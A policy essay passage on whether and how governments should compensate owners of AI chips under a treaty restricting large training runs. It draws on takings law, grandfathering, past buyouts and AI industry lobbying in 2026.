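The legal scholar Louis Kaplow extended the argument from land to almost every change in law. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that uncertainty about government action resembles other uncertainty, which people normally leave markets to handle. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compared this risk to flooding. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains. Similarly, manufacturers make too much of a potentially harmful product if the government would compensate them for a ban. A company buying chips for very large training runs is in a similar position to those manufacturers.

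Kaplow also explains how partial compensation can protect owners more than a government intends. Suppose the government covers half of a loss and the owner insures the other half. The insurer charges more as the owner invests more, but the government does not, so the owner still ignores half of any additional loss. Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity could serve as this insurance for chips if it covered a shutdown required by law.

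Paying only for losses that nobody else covers would give owners less reason to arrange their own protection. Governments could subtract from an owner's compensation any fees it could still collect from its customers, as suggested in an earlier section. By Kaplow's reasoning, owners who expected this would stop bargaining for contracts that kept customers paying. Governments could avoid this by subtracting only fees from contracts signed before the rule became public.

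This case against compensation assumes that the ban is a good idea. If AI training were safe and a government banned it by mistake, discouraging investment beforehand would add to the harm. Kaplow points out that discouraging investment would still have one benefit, because less equipment would be built only to become worthless under the ban.

### Risk, insurance and governments that ignore costs

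One reply to Kaplow is that owners dislike risk and cannot insure against it. Shavell (2024) cites two earlier papers that noted the lack of insurance against legal change and suggested government compensation as a substitute. Kaplow answers that large companies hardly need such protection, because their many shareholders each bear a small part of any loss. That is convincing for Amazon or Google, but less so for a university or for a neocloud that a single shutdown could bankrupt.

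Where insurance markets fail, Kaplow prefers compulsory insurance with a proper premium. For chips, this could be a levy on each purchase that goes into a compensation fund. In the example above, a 25% chance of receiving $30,000 would require a levy of $7,500. The levy would remove the incentive to buy too many chips while still protecting the owner. The rate would be hard to set because nobody knows the chance of a ban.

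Another reply is that a government might ban uses of chips whose benefits outweighed their risks if it did not have to pay for the chips. *Regulatory Takings* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) describes this problem as "fiscal illusion", in which a government counts only the costs in its own budget. Kaplow notes that such a government does not collect the benefits of its actions either, so making it pay all the costs could stop it from acting when it should. The evidence is limited, but US federal highway money tended to shift toward states that had to pay less compensation. A government facing a bill of several hundred billion dollars for chips might likewise postpone a necessary ban.

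Miceli and Segerson propose a rule intended to deal with both problems, under which the government pays full compensation if its action does more harm than good and nothing otherwise. The rule would be hard to apply here because a court would have to decide whether the danger from AI justified the ban, which governments and companies would already be disputing.

Owners might also try to make a ban less likely. If a government will act only when the benefits exceed the value of the property, an owner who expects too little compensation has a reason to overinvest so that the property becomes too valuable to take. Kaplow doubts that one investor can have much influence on a rule that covers a whole industry. But a few hyperscalers own most of the world's AI chips, so each of them could noticeably raise the cost of a ban by buying more. Refusing compensation in order to discourage buying before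 a ban might therefore encourage it.

Not every model finds that compensation leads to overinvestment. *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* (Miceli, 2007) finds that the compensation rule does not affect how much landowners invest, in a model where the landowners themselves authorize how much land the government acquires. This result probably does not apply to chip owners, because they are a small group and other taxpayers would pay most of their compensation.

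### Exempting existing chips

Governments often exempt existing assets from a new rule instead of paying their owners, a practice known as grandfathering. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, defends it with the example of a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago, before a better one became available. A new factory should install the better scrubber, but the old factory would have to pay for a second scrubber and gain only the improvement over the first. If that improvement is worth less than the second scrubber costs, the old factory should keep the one it has.

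For chips, this argument supports exemptions from some rules but not others. Suppose moving an existing cluster to an approved site costs $5 million and adds safety worth $3 million, compared with monitoring it where it is. The cluster should stay. But if placing a new cluster there costs only $1 million extra, the government should require it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues roughly follows this logic in letting the largest sites keep their chips.

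An exemption from the limit on training would be much harder to defend, because a cluster bought before a treaty may have no safeguards, whereas the old scrubber in Shavell's example already removes some of the smoke. Shavell also criticizes the long exemptions that American law gave old power plants, which let owners modify the plants heavily and keep polluting. Huber (2019) calls the treatment of coal plants under the Clean Air Act the most notorious example of overgenerous relief, and warns that such exemptions can encourage owners to keep aging assets running.

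Shavell and Kaplow disagree less than they appear to. Shavell accepts the case against grandfathering when owners must pay for all the harm they cause, because they will decide correctly whether to replace old equipment. Owners cannot make that choice under a rule that requires a particular standard, as a chip treaty would, so exempting existing equipment can be useful.

Exemptions also affect what companies do before the law changes. The legal scholar Saul Levmore has argued that transition rules should encourage people to anticipate better laws and adjust early. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review article, finds that exemptions instead remove users' incentive to cut pollution before regulation begins. An AI company that installed monitoring equipment voluntarily in 2026 would be worse off than a rival that waited for a subsidy. A government could avoid this by reimbursing early installations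 on the same terms as later ones.

### Evidence from refrigerants and export controls

The refrigerant HCFC-22 provides some of the best evidence that companies produce more of something harmful when they are paid to get rid of it. Making HCFC-22 also creates HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that the United Nations carbon credit program counted as 11,700 times as powerful as carbon dioxide. Factories in developing countries earned one credit for each ton of carbon dioxide equivalent they avoided by destroying HFC-23. A factory whose HFC-23 amounted to 3% of its HCFC-22 output earned 351 credits per ton of refrigerant, worth about €3,500 at €10 each. Michael Wara estimated in *Nature* in 2007 that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant.

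The program admitted only factories that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, and it capped their credits based on past output. These limits gave companies no reason to build new factories for the credits, but existing factories could still profit by producing up to the cap. In a 2011 article in *Climate Policy*, Lambert Schneider compared periods when the same factories could and could not claim credits. The factories created significantly less HFC-23 when they could not, and their output of HCFC-22 seemed to depend mainly on the program's rules. In 2015, Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported similar behavior in Russia under a related program, where all the projects that destroyed HFC-23 or SF₆, another industrial gas, had increased their waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the increase.

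Chip buyers would usually have less to gain, because they would have to spend $30,000 to qualify for a payment of at most $30,000. The risk of speculative buying would be much greater if a government paid the original price for old chips. If it were expected to pay $30,000 for the three-year-old H100 in an earlier example, which was worth about $14,000, a speculator who saw a 50% chance of a ban could profit by buying the chip and leaving it unused.

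Chinese companies have bought chips and chipmaking machines early to get ahead of export controls. In August 2023, the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. Two months later, the United States announced rules that stopped sales of the A800. China's share of machine sales at the Dutch equipment maker ASML rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 as the Netherlands introduced its own controls, although ASML attributed much of the rise to older orders.

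None of these buyers expected compensation. They hurried because the controls would not take away chips they had already received, so their behavior is better evidence about exemptions than about payment. Costello and Grainger model this kind of rush in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*. In their model, companies that expect to receive pollution or extraction rights in proportion to past output overproduce before the market for those rights starts, which can leave the environment worse off than if there were no regulation. Governments would invite the same response if they allotted permits for AI computing according to how many chips each company owned when the treaty began.

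### Expected rescues

Companies can expect compensation that nobody has promised. Kaplow observes that if a government keeps announcing one policy and following another, people will eventually expect the second. In the example of the $36,000 chip, a company that saw a 40% chance of being paid the full price would break even on the purchase, even if the law promised no compensation.

*After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper (Ramzanali, 2026), reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer expressed hope that the federal government might guarantee financing for data centers and chips. OpenAI's leaders later retreated from the remark, and the White House disavowed it. J.P. Morgan analysts cited in the paper estimated how much AI investment each capital market could absorb and found that the remaining $1.4 trillion might need "alternative capital" or government money.

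Ramzanali, writing about a market crash rather than a treaty, argues that Congress should not bail out AI companies, related technology companies or the financial firms that backed them. Ramzanali says any relief should give the public something in return, such as shares. Requiring shares in return for compensation would also weaken the incentive to overbuy. If a company received $30,000 for a chip but gave up shares worth $20,000, its net payment would be $10,000, and the $36,000 chip would again be a bad purchase.

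Ramzanali also proposes that public bodies buy data centers cheaply from bankrupt owners and use them as a public cloud, a government-run computing service. Owners who expected to sell at bankruptcy prices would have little reason to overbuild. But if the government restricted the chips, waited for the restrictions to bankrupt their owners and then bought the hardware at a discount, the owners would reasonably call this a way of avoiding compensation.

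Investors may also doubt a firm policy against rescues. Ramzanali notes that the government rescued Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, although the bank was not on the list of institutions whose failure would threaten the whole financial system. A treaty that hurt pension funds and insurers could create similar pressure for a rescue. If investors did not believe a promise to pay nothing, announcing a modest payment in advance might discourage overinvestment more effectively.

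### Low payment and hidden chips

If owners expect too little compensation, they may evade the law instead of investing less. Miceli and Segerson give the example of a landowner who cuts down trees early so that the government cannot declare them the habitat of an endangered species. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael tested this in a 2003 study of more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina. Owners were more likely to cut trees, and cut them younger, when their land was close to colonies of the protected red-cockaded woodpecker.

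A chip owner could move hardware to a country outside the treaty or keep it out of the official inventory. Suppose a hidden chip would be worth $20,000, but the owner has a 30% chance of losing it and paying a $10,000 fine. Hiding it is worth 0.7 × $20,000 − 0.3 × $10,000, or $11,000. The owner would declare the chip for a payment of $12,000 but not for $5,000. Raising the fine to $30,000 would cut the value of hiding the chip to $5,000, so penalties can replace some of the payment if inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding it.

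Any payment large enough to persuade owners to come forward with hidden chips may also encourage people to buy chips before a ban. If buyers saw a 25% chance of a ban, a $12,000 payment would be worth $3,000 to them, or a tenth of the price of a new chip. Heavier fines do not encourage buying in this way.

### Designing the payment

Miceli and Segerson's version of the investment rule suggests a way to compensate owners without distorting their purchases. If an owner invests *x* dollars, the property is worth V(x) without a taking and the government pays C(x) if it takes it. The owner keeps investing until

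pC′(x) + (1 − p)V′(x) = 1

where C′ and V′ are the amounts that one more dollar of investment adds to the payment and to the property's value. The best choice for society is (1 − p)V′(x) = 1. The two match if C′(x) is zero, meaning that further investment does not raise the payment. The government can then pay a large sum, as long as buying another chip would not increase it.

A cut-off date does this by limiting payment to chips an owner already had on a certain day. The next table applies several designs to the company from the first table, assuming it owned 5,000 of its chips by the cut-off date.

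**The same company under different payment rules**

| Rule | Chips bought in total | Government pays if a ban comes |
|---|---|---|
| Full price for every chip | 10,000 | $300 million |
| Full price up to the cut-off date, half price afterward | 8,333 | $200 million |
| Full price up to the cut-off date, nothing afterward | 6,667 | $150 million |
| Full price, with a limit of $100 million per owner | 6,667 | $100 million |
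| Full price, with a levy of $7,500 on each purchase | 6,667 | $200 million, less $50 million from the levy |

The cutoff date for compensation would have to come before companies could react to it. Nash argues in *Allocation and Uncertainty* (2009) that a government handing out rights based on past behavior should look at behavior from before it announced the plan, and that legal uncertainty makes it harder for companies to change their behavior to qualify. A buyer who thought there was an even chance that the date had already passed would value the promised payment half as much. The Montreal Protocol's fund used a fixed cutoff date in 1995, but for equipment that companies replaced far more slowly than chips.

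The stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so if compensation covered only chips bought before a cut-off date one year ahead of a ban, roughly 70% of chips would be excluded. This would save a great deal of money but give the owners of those chips a strong reason to fight or evade the law. American owners could still sue for a taking, since announcing that the government might stop paying would not remove a constitutional right. Lenders would probably charge more to finance chips bought after the date, which would slow purchases even before a treaty was signed.

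Limits on compensation per owner have a similar effect on large companies. A company that has already reached a $100 million limit would receive nothing more for buying another chip, while a university with 50 chips would still be fully covered. Companies might respond by dividing their chips among subsidiaries, and CoreWeave already uses separate legal entities for its loans. Officials would therefore have to count all chips under common control together.

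Declining payments mainly affect how soon owners give up their chips. A three-year-old H100 earns about $730 a month after running costs, so the payment would have to fall by more than that each month to make waiting unprofitable. If it fell by $1,000 a month, most owners of such chips would sell quickly. Newer chips earn more, so payments for them would have to fall faster.

A more direct way to discourage hiding would be to pay only owners who declare their chips promptly. A government could pay a small part of the price when an owner registered a chip and the rest when inspectors confirmed that it was in a monitored facility. Owners who missed the deadline would lose the payment and face a fine. For chips bought after the cut-off date, the government could offer an amnesty and pay for transport, but not pay for the chips themselves. Their owners would then have a safe way to comply, and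 the offer would give people little reason to buy a $30,000 chip.

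## Paying opponents to accept a ban

A side payment is money or another benefit that persuades a party to stop opposing an agreement that would hurt it. A legislature would have to approve any payment to chip owners, and the companies with the most to lose would try to influence the vote. Whether a side payment would persuade chip owners depends partly on why they oppose regulation, and their recent political spending gives some evidence of their reasons.

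### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the US midterm elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). Donors gave much more, over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists two dormant Meta committees with $65 million between them.

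Most of the money went through two networks with opposing aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, received $20 million from Anthropic in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic's gifts went to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

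The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in a Democratic primary for Congress, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

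The industry then mostly avoided close races. Sledge's analysis, published days before the vote, found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Two pro-AI super PACs spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

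OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Moore reports in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026) that a nonprofit backed by Andreessen and Brockman says it has $50 million for state campaigns in favor of data centers.

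These are small sums for this industry. The super PACs' $79 million is about 0.01% of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to invest in 2026. A law that threatened their hardware could prompt far more political spending.

### Does exposure explain the opposition?

Companies that own large numbers of chips spend more on lobbying than those that rent them, but their spending has not been rising. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of 2026, roughly the same as in earlier years. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their hardware, yet Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million. These figures are weak evidence of motive, because Google and Microsoft lobby on many subjects besides AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were also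 growing quickly, and Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it, which would give any AI company reason to hire lobbyists.

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 is better evidence, because it would have helped some companies and hurt others. It would have made chip makers certify that they had met American demand before exporting advanced chips to countries such as China. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, lobbied against it. Amazon and Microsoft supported it. The act would also have exempted "trusted entities" from export licenses, making it easier for the two companies to operate abroad, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025). All three companies' positions closely matched their interests. But Meta and Google would presumably have gotten chips sooner too, and Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* reports that neither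 took a public position. Congress left the measure out of that year's defense bill.

Views on slowing AI down are harder to interpret. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants companies to develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have called for pacing it (Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). Nvidia would lose orders in a slowdown, while a coordinated one might protect the leading AI companies from competitors. But people who sincerely feared the technology would also ask for a slowdown, so we can't tell from this disagreement whether the executives are motivated by self-interest or conviction.

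Anthropic is the hardest case for the theory that exposure drives opposition. It has roughly $400 billion of commitments tied to Google's chips, yet it funds a campaign for tighter rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's business interests influenced a draft bill it circulated to lawmakers. Under the bill, the government would have to persuade a court to block a dangerous model, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part that overrides state laws. Hashim also thinks the company was protecting itself from an administration that had targeted it. Exposure may therefore affect which rules a company will accept more than whether it supports regulation.

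No major company appears to have taken a position on consolidation, and no current bill has made it necessary. The bill that comes closest to doing so is probably the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow or restrict the "inputs" to developing frontier models, which could include computing power. Lenders have been less visible in these debates, and some might welcome a buyout that repaid their loans.

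### When a side payment changes a vote

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. In the earlier calculation, restricting the world's chips in place cost their owners $135 billion. The five hyperscalers that own 71% of the chips would lose about $19 billion each on average. A $100 million campaign that reduced the chance of such a law by one percentage point would be worth $190 million to one of them, so that company would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign.

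Ordinary people have less reason to organize. A $100 billion compensation bill would cost about $750 per American household, and the same one-point change would be worth only $7.50 to each. Preventing a disaster would be worth far more, but each household would get that benefit whether or not it helped.

The ballot measures show that large groups can still win. Voting takes little effort, and a data center next door is a much more immediate concern than a tax bill. Consolidation would leave the largest data centers running, so expecting the same turnout for it would be risky.

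A company that fights a law still faces some chance that it will pass. Let *L* be the company's loss under the law, *q* the chance that the law passes despite its opposition, and *F* the cost of fighting. The company does better by accepting a payment *S* if

S > (1 − q)L − F

If a ban would cost a company $19 billion and a campaign against it would cost $500 million, a company that sees a 60% chance of defeat would want at least $7.1 billion to accept the ban. If it sees a 95% chance, $450 million is enough. A government could therefore offer much less once the law looked likely to pass, though by then it might not need the company's consent.

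The payment also has to reach people who can influence votes. If the United States joined the agreement through a formal treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it, so 34 could block it. Paying Amazon would help only if its position influenced enough senators' votes.

### The tobacco quota buyout

In 2004, Congress paid tobacco farmers and landowners to give up a quota system that had protected them since the 1930s. To keep prices high, the government had limited how much tobacco each farm could sell. Many quota owners had stopped farming and rented their quotas to active growers. As demand for American tobacco fell, the government cut the main quotas by about half in seven years, so owners earned less each year, and further cuts looked likely.

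The Fair and Equitable Tobacco Reform Act ended the quotas. It paid owners a total of $7 for each pound of quota and growers $3, in ten equal annual installments. People who both owned quota and grew the tobacco received both payments. Growers could then sell as much as they liked or stop. Manufacturers and importers of tobacco products funded the buyout through a levy based on market share, up to a total of $10.14 billion. In return, they benefited from tobacco prices that fell by roughly a fifth once the quotas ended.

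Earlier attempts had failed because they combined payments to farmers with measures that manufacturers opposed. A 1998 bill by Senator John McCain would also have raised cigarette prices by $1.10 a pack and let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco. After an expensive industry advertising campaign, it won 57 of the 60 Senate votes it needed to proceed. In July 2004, the Senate voted 78 to 15 for a buyout combined with FDA regulation, but House negotiators refused the regulation. Congress passed the buyout without FDA regulation in a corporate tax bill it was eager to pass because Europe had imposed tariffs over an American export subsidy. The FDA did not get the power to regulate tobacco until 2009.

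Tobacco farmers received their buyout five years before public-health advocates won the regulation they wanted. If a government wanted compensation to help pass restrictions on chips, it would need to put the payments and the restrictions in the same law and pay owners only as they complied. Otherwise, the companies might collect the payments and then defeat the restrictions.

The tobacco buyout also had a political advantage that chip compensation would lack. It paid several hundred thousand people, concentrated in a few states whose legislators badly wanted it. Chip compensation would go mostly to a handful of companies, and seven in ten Americans oppose data centers being built near them, according to Campaign Legal Center. Legislators could find the payments harder to defend than the law itself.

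Ten-year installments would also be worth much less to chip owners than their face value. At 12% interest, similar to what CoreWeave pays on some of its loans, $1 billion in ten annual payments is worth about $565 million today. Tobacco farmers could sell their future payments to a bank for a lump sum. If chip owners could do the same, a bank would probably apply a lower rate, because the government would owe the money. At 5%, the payments would be worth about $770 million.

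### Stranded costs in the electricity industry

In the 1990s, many American states planned to let customers choose their electricity supplier. Utilities had built expensive power plants, many of them nuclear, under rules that normally let them recover the cost through customers' bills. In a competitive market, they could not charge enough to do so. The rating agency Moody's estimated these stranded costs at $135 billion in 1995. Without adjusting for inflation, that happens to equal the earlier estimate for restricting AI chips in place.

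Federal regulators let utilities recover some of the cost from wholesale customers that left. Their 1996 rule, Order 888, set the charge as

(R − M) × T

where *R* is the yearly revenue the utility expected from the customer, *M* is what the freed-up power would earn on the market, and *T* is how many years the utility could reasonably have expected the customer to stay. If the customer had paid $10 million a year, the power would now fetch $7 million and the utility had expected five more years, the charge was $15 million. The rule covered only contracts signed by July 11, 1994, which gave it a cut-off date.

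California spread the cost of its big utilities' old investments over nearly everyone. A 1996 law, which the legislature passed unanimously, froze electricity rates and let the utilities pay off those investments with the difference between the frozen rates and the lower cost of power. Customers who switched suppliers still had to pay. Consumer groups tried to repeal much of this in a 1998 referendum, but the utilities heavily outspent them and voters rejected the repeal by nearly three to one.

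The plan relied on power staying cheap. In 2000, wholesale prices rose far above the frozen rates, and PG&E, one of the state's largest utilities, filed for bankruptcy the next year. A scheme that compensated chip owners from high computing rents could fail similarly if rents fell.

A 5% levy on permitted computing would raise $10.5 billion a year if 15 million H100-equivalents each earned $14,000 a year, which is $2 an hour for 80% of the time. Collecting $135 billion would take about 13 years, assuming rental prices held up. The levy would have to cover computing that companies do for themselves, or they would move work in-house to avoid it. Even then, the hyperscalers would be paying much of their own compensation, and customers who had nothing to do with the dangerous uses would be paying too.

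Utilities also had a better claim to payment than chip owners would. J. Gregory Sidak and Daniel Spulber argued in 1997 that regulators had, in effect, signed a contract with utilities. The utilities had to serve everyone in their area and accept limits on their profits, and in return could expect to recover their costs. Critics replied that nobody had promised to protect utilities from competition, and that shareholders had already earned returns that reflected the risk. That reply applies even more strongly to AI companies, which have no duty to serve the public and no limit on their profits.

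### Britain's payment to slave owners

The most disturbing precedent is Britain's 1833 abolition of slavery in most of its empire. Parliament granted slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, and gave nothing to the roughly 800,000 people it was freeing. It also compensated owners with forced labor, by requiring most of the freed people to keep working for them without pay, as "apprentices", for up to six more years. Public protest ended the apprenticeships early, in 1838.

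The British government had first offered a £15 million loan. Planters and merchants, some of whom sat in Parliament, negotiated a larger grant instead. Officials valued the enslaved people at £45 million, and the grant covered less than half of that. The government borrowed most of the money, and taxpayers finished repaying the debt in 2015.

Defenders of the payment said the state had made slaveholding legal and profited from it, so it should not put the whole cost on owners. They also said Parliament would not have passed abolition without the payment. In the first argument, the owners are the injured party, although they had harmed the people they enslaved. The second could be true even if the owners deserved nothing. But a major revolt in Jamaica and an electoral reform that weakened the planters in Parliament had already made abolition more likely, so by the reasoning above, a smaller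 payment might have been enough.

Although owning a computer chip is not remotely comparable to enslaving a person, the compensation paid to slave owners shows that a side payment can be politically useful and still unjust, and that the bargain can entirely exclude the people who were harmed.

### Do AI companies deserve payment?

One argument against paying is that nobody has a right to endanger others, so a government that bans a dangerous activity takes nothing that belonged to the owner. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). Kansas had banned alcohol, which reduced the value of Peter Mugler's brewery from $10,000 to $2,500, and the Court awarded him nothing. When the United States banned alcohol in 1920, brewers and distillers received no federal compensation either.

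This argument is strong for training runs but weaker for the hardware, since most chips do work that even the draft treaty would allow. A law that idled a whole cluster because inspectors could not yet tell safe from unsafe use would also stop harmless work.

AI companies can also hardly claim that a ban surprised them, because their own leaders have warned that the technology could be catastrophic. The pension funds that lent money for data centers knew less about the risks, and a university that bought 24 chips for medical research did not create the danger. A government could pay such lenders and owners in full while giving the developers of the most advanced models little or nothing. It would have to trace the chips through leases and subsidiaries to find out who had used them and for what.

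The best reason to pay the developers anyway is to get the ban sooner. Paying them $50 billion that they did not deserve could be worth far more than it cost if it brought a necessary ban forward by two years. This applies only if they would otherwise manage to delay the ban. The payment would also reward them for being able to do so, and other industries would notice. A government that paid for this reason should probably say so, because calling the payment compensation would suggest that the public had wronged the companies.

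### Four ways to pay

An owner of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have paid about $3.25 billion for the hardware. If the chips stay in place under restrictions, the owner would lose about $406 million at the earlier loss rate of one-eighth. The table compares four ways to compensate the owner.

**Payments to one owner for a $406 million loss**

| Form | What the owner gets | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
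| Cash | $406 million | Taxpayers |
| Guaranteed rent of $2 an hour for permitted use | Nothing while rents stay at $2; $280 million a year if they fall to $1.60 | Taxpayers |
| Tax credit | $406 million, if the owner owes that much tax | Taxpayers |
| Rights to operate in monitored facilities | $70 million a year if scarcity raises rents by 10 cents an hour | Customers |

Cash is the simplest form of compensation and the easiest to attack, because both owners and voters would know exactly what owners were getting. For small owners, a reverse auction like Germany's for hard-coal plants could keep the price down.

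A **rent guarantee** would appeal to lenders because it protects the income that repays their loans. It could also cost the government nothing if chips became scarce. But the government would take on the risk of an AI glut, which would have hurt owners even without a treaty. If rents fell by 20% across the 15 million chips in the levy example, a guarantee for all of them would cost $42 billion a year.

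**Tax relief** attracts less attention than cash, though it costs the public just as much. It suits profitable companies such as Google and Microsoft but does little for a neocloud with no taxable profit, unless it comes as a credit that the government pays in cash or lets owners sell. A write-off might not help even the profitable companies. Since 2025, American law has generally let businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, so many owners would have nothing left to deduct.

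**Operating rights** would have the most interesting political effects. If every legal chip needed a permit and the agreement limited the number of permits, existing owners would benefit from keeping the limit. Over six years, the permits in the table would earn the owner about $420 million, slightly more than it had lost. A former opponent could end up defending the treaty, though it would also oppose issuing permits to new competitors. Tobacco quotas were rights of this kind, and the final bill for the buyout shows how expensive they can be to remove. Permits that expired after five years would avoid most of that problem.

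### Competing with expected profits

None of these payments would come close to what investors hope to earn from advanced AI. Campaign Legal Center reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion. They own few chips, so nearly all of that value comes from expected profits, and a scheme that paid for hardware would give them almost nothing. Matching both valuations would cost about $2 trillion, twice what all the world's AI hardware and data center buildings had cost by the end of 2025, and would be hard to justify even if a government could afford it.

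The payment could be much smaller if a ban also saved companies the cost of competing. Suppose four AI companies are racing to develop a technology worth $8 trillion to whichever gets it first. If there is a 10% chance that one of them succeeds, and each is equally likely to win, each company's chance is worth $200 billion. A company that would spend $150 billion on the race gives up only $50 billion by stopping when everyone else stops. A company that stopped alone would want more, because rivals with better models would take its existing customers. A small chance that the race would end in disaster for everyone, including shareholders, would reduce the $50 billion further.

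This may be part of why some AI companies have asked for a coordinated slowdown without asking to be paid for it. Hsiao (2026) reports in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* that these companies want restraint and independent oversight but say they cannot arrange them alone. Asking for a slowdown is much easier than accepting a ban, and investors who expect their company to win the race would still object.

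A government needs enough votes to pass a ban, not the support of every opponent. It might get those votes by paying lenders, small owners and cloud companies, leaving only the most ambitious developers opposed. The hyperscalers could be easier to win over than their AI ambitions suggest, since a halt to the AI race would let them stop spending that they increasingly lack the cash for.

Nvidia would be the hardest to win over, because it would lose as revenue whatever its customers saved. It took in $89 billion from data centers in one quarter of 2026, nearly as much as the $96 billion that restricting chips in place would cost all five hyperscalers combined.
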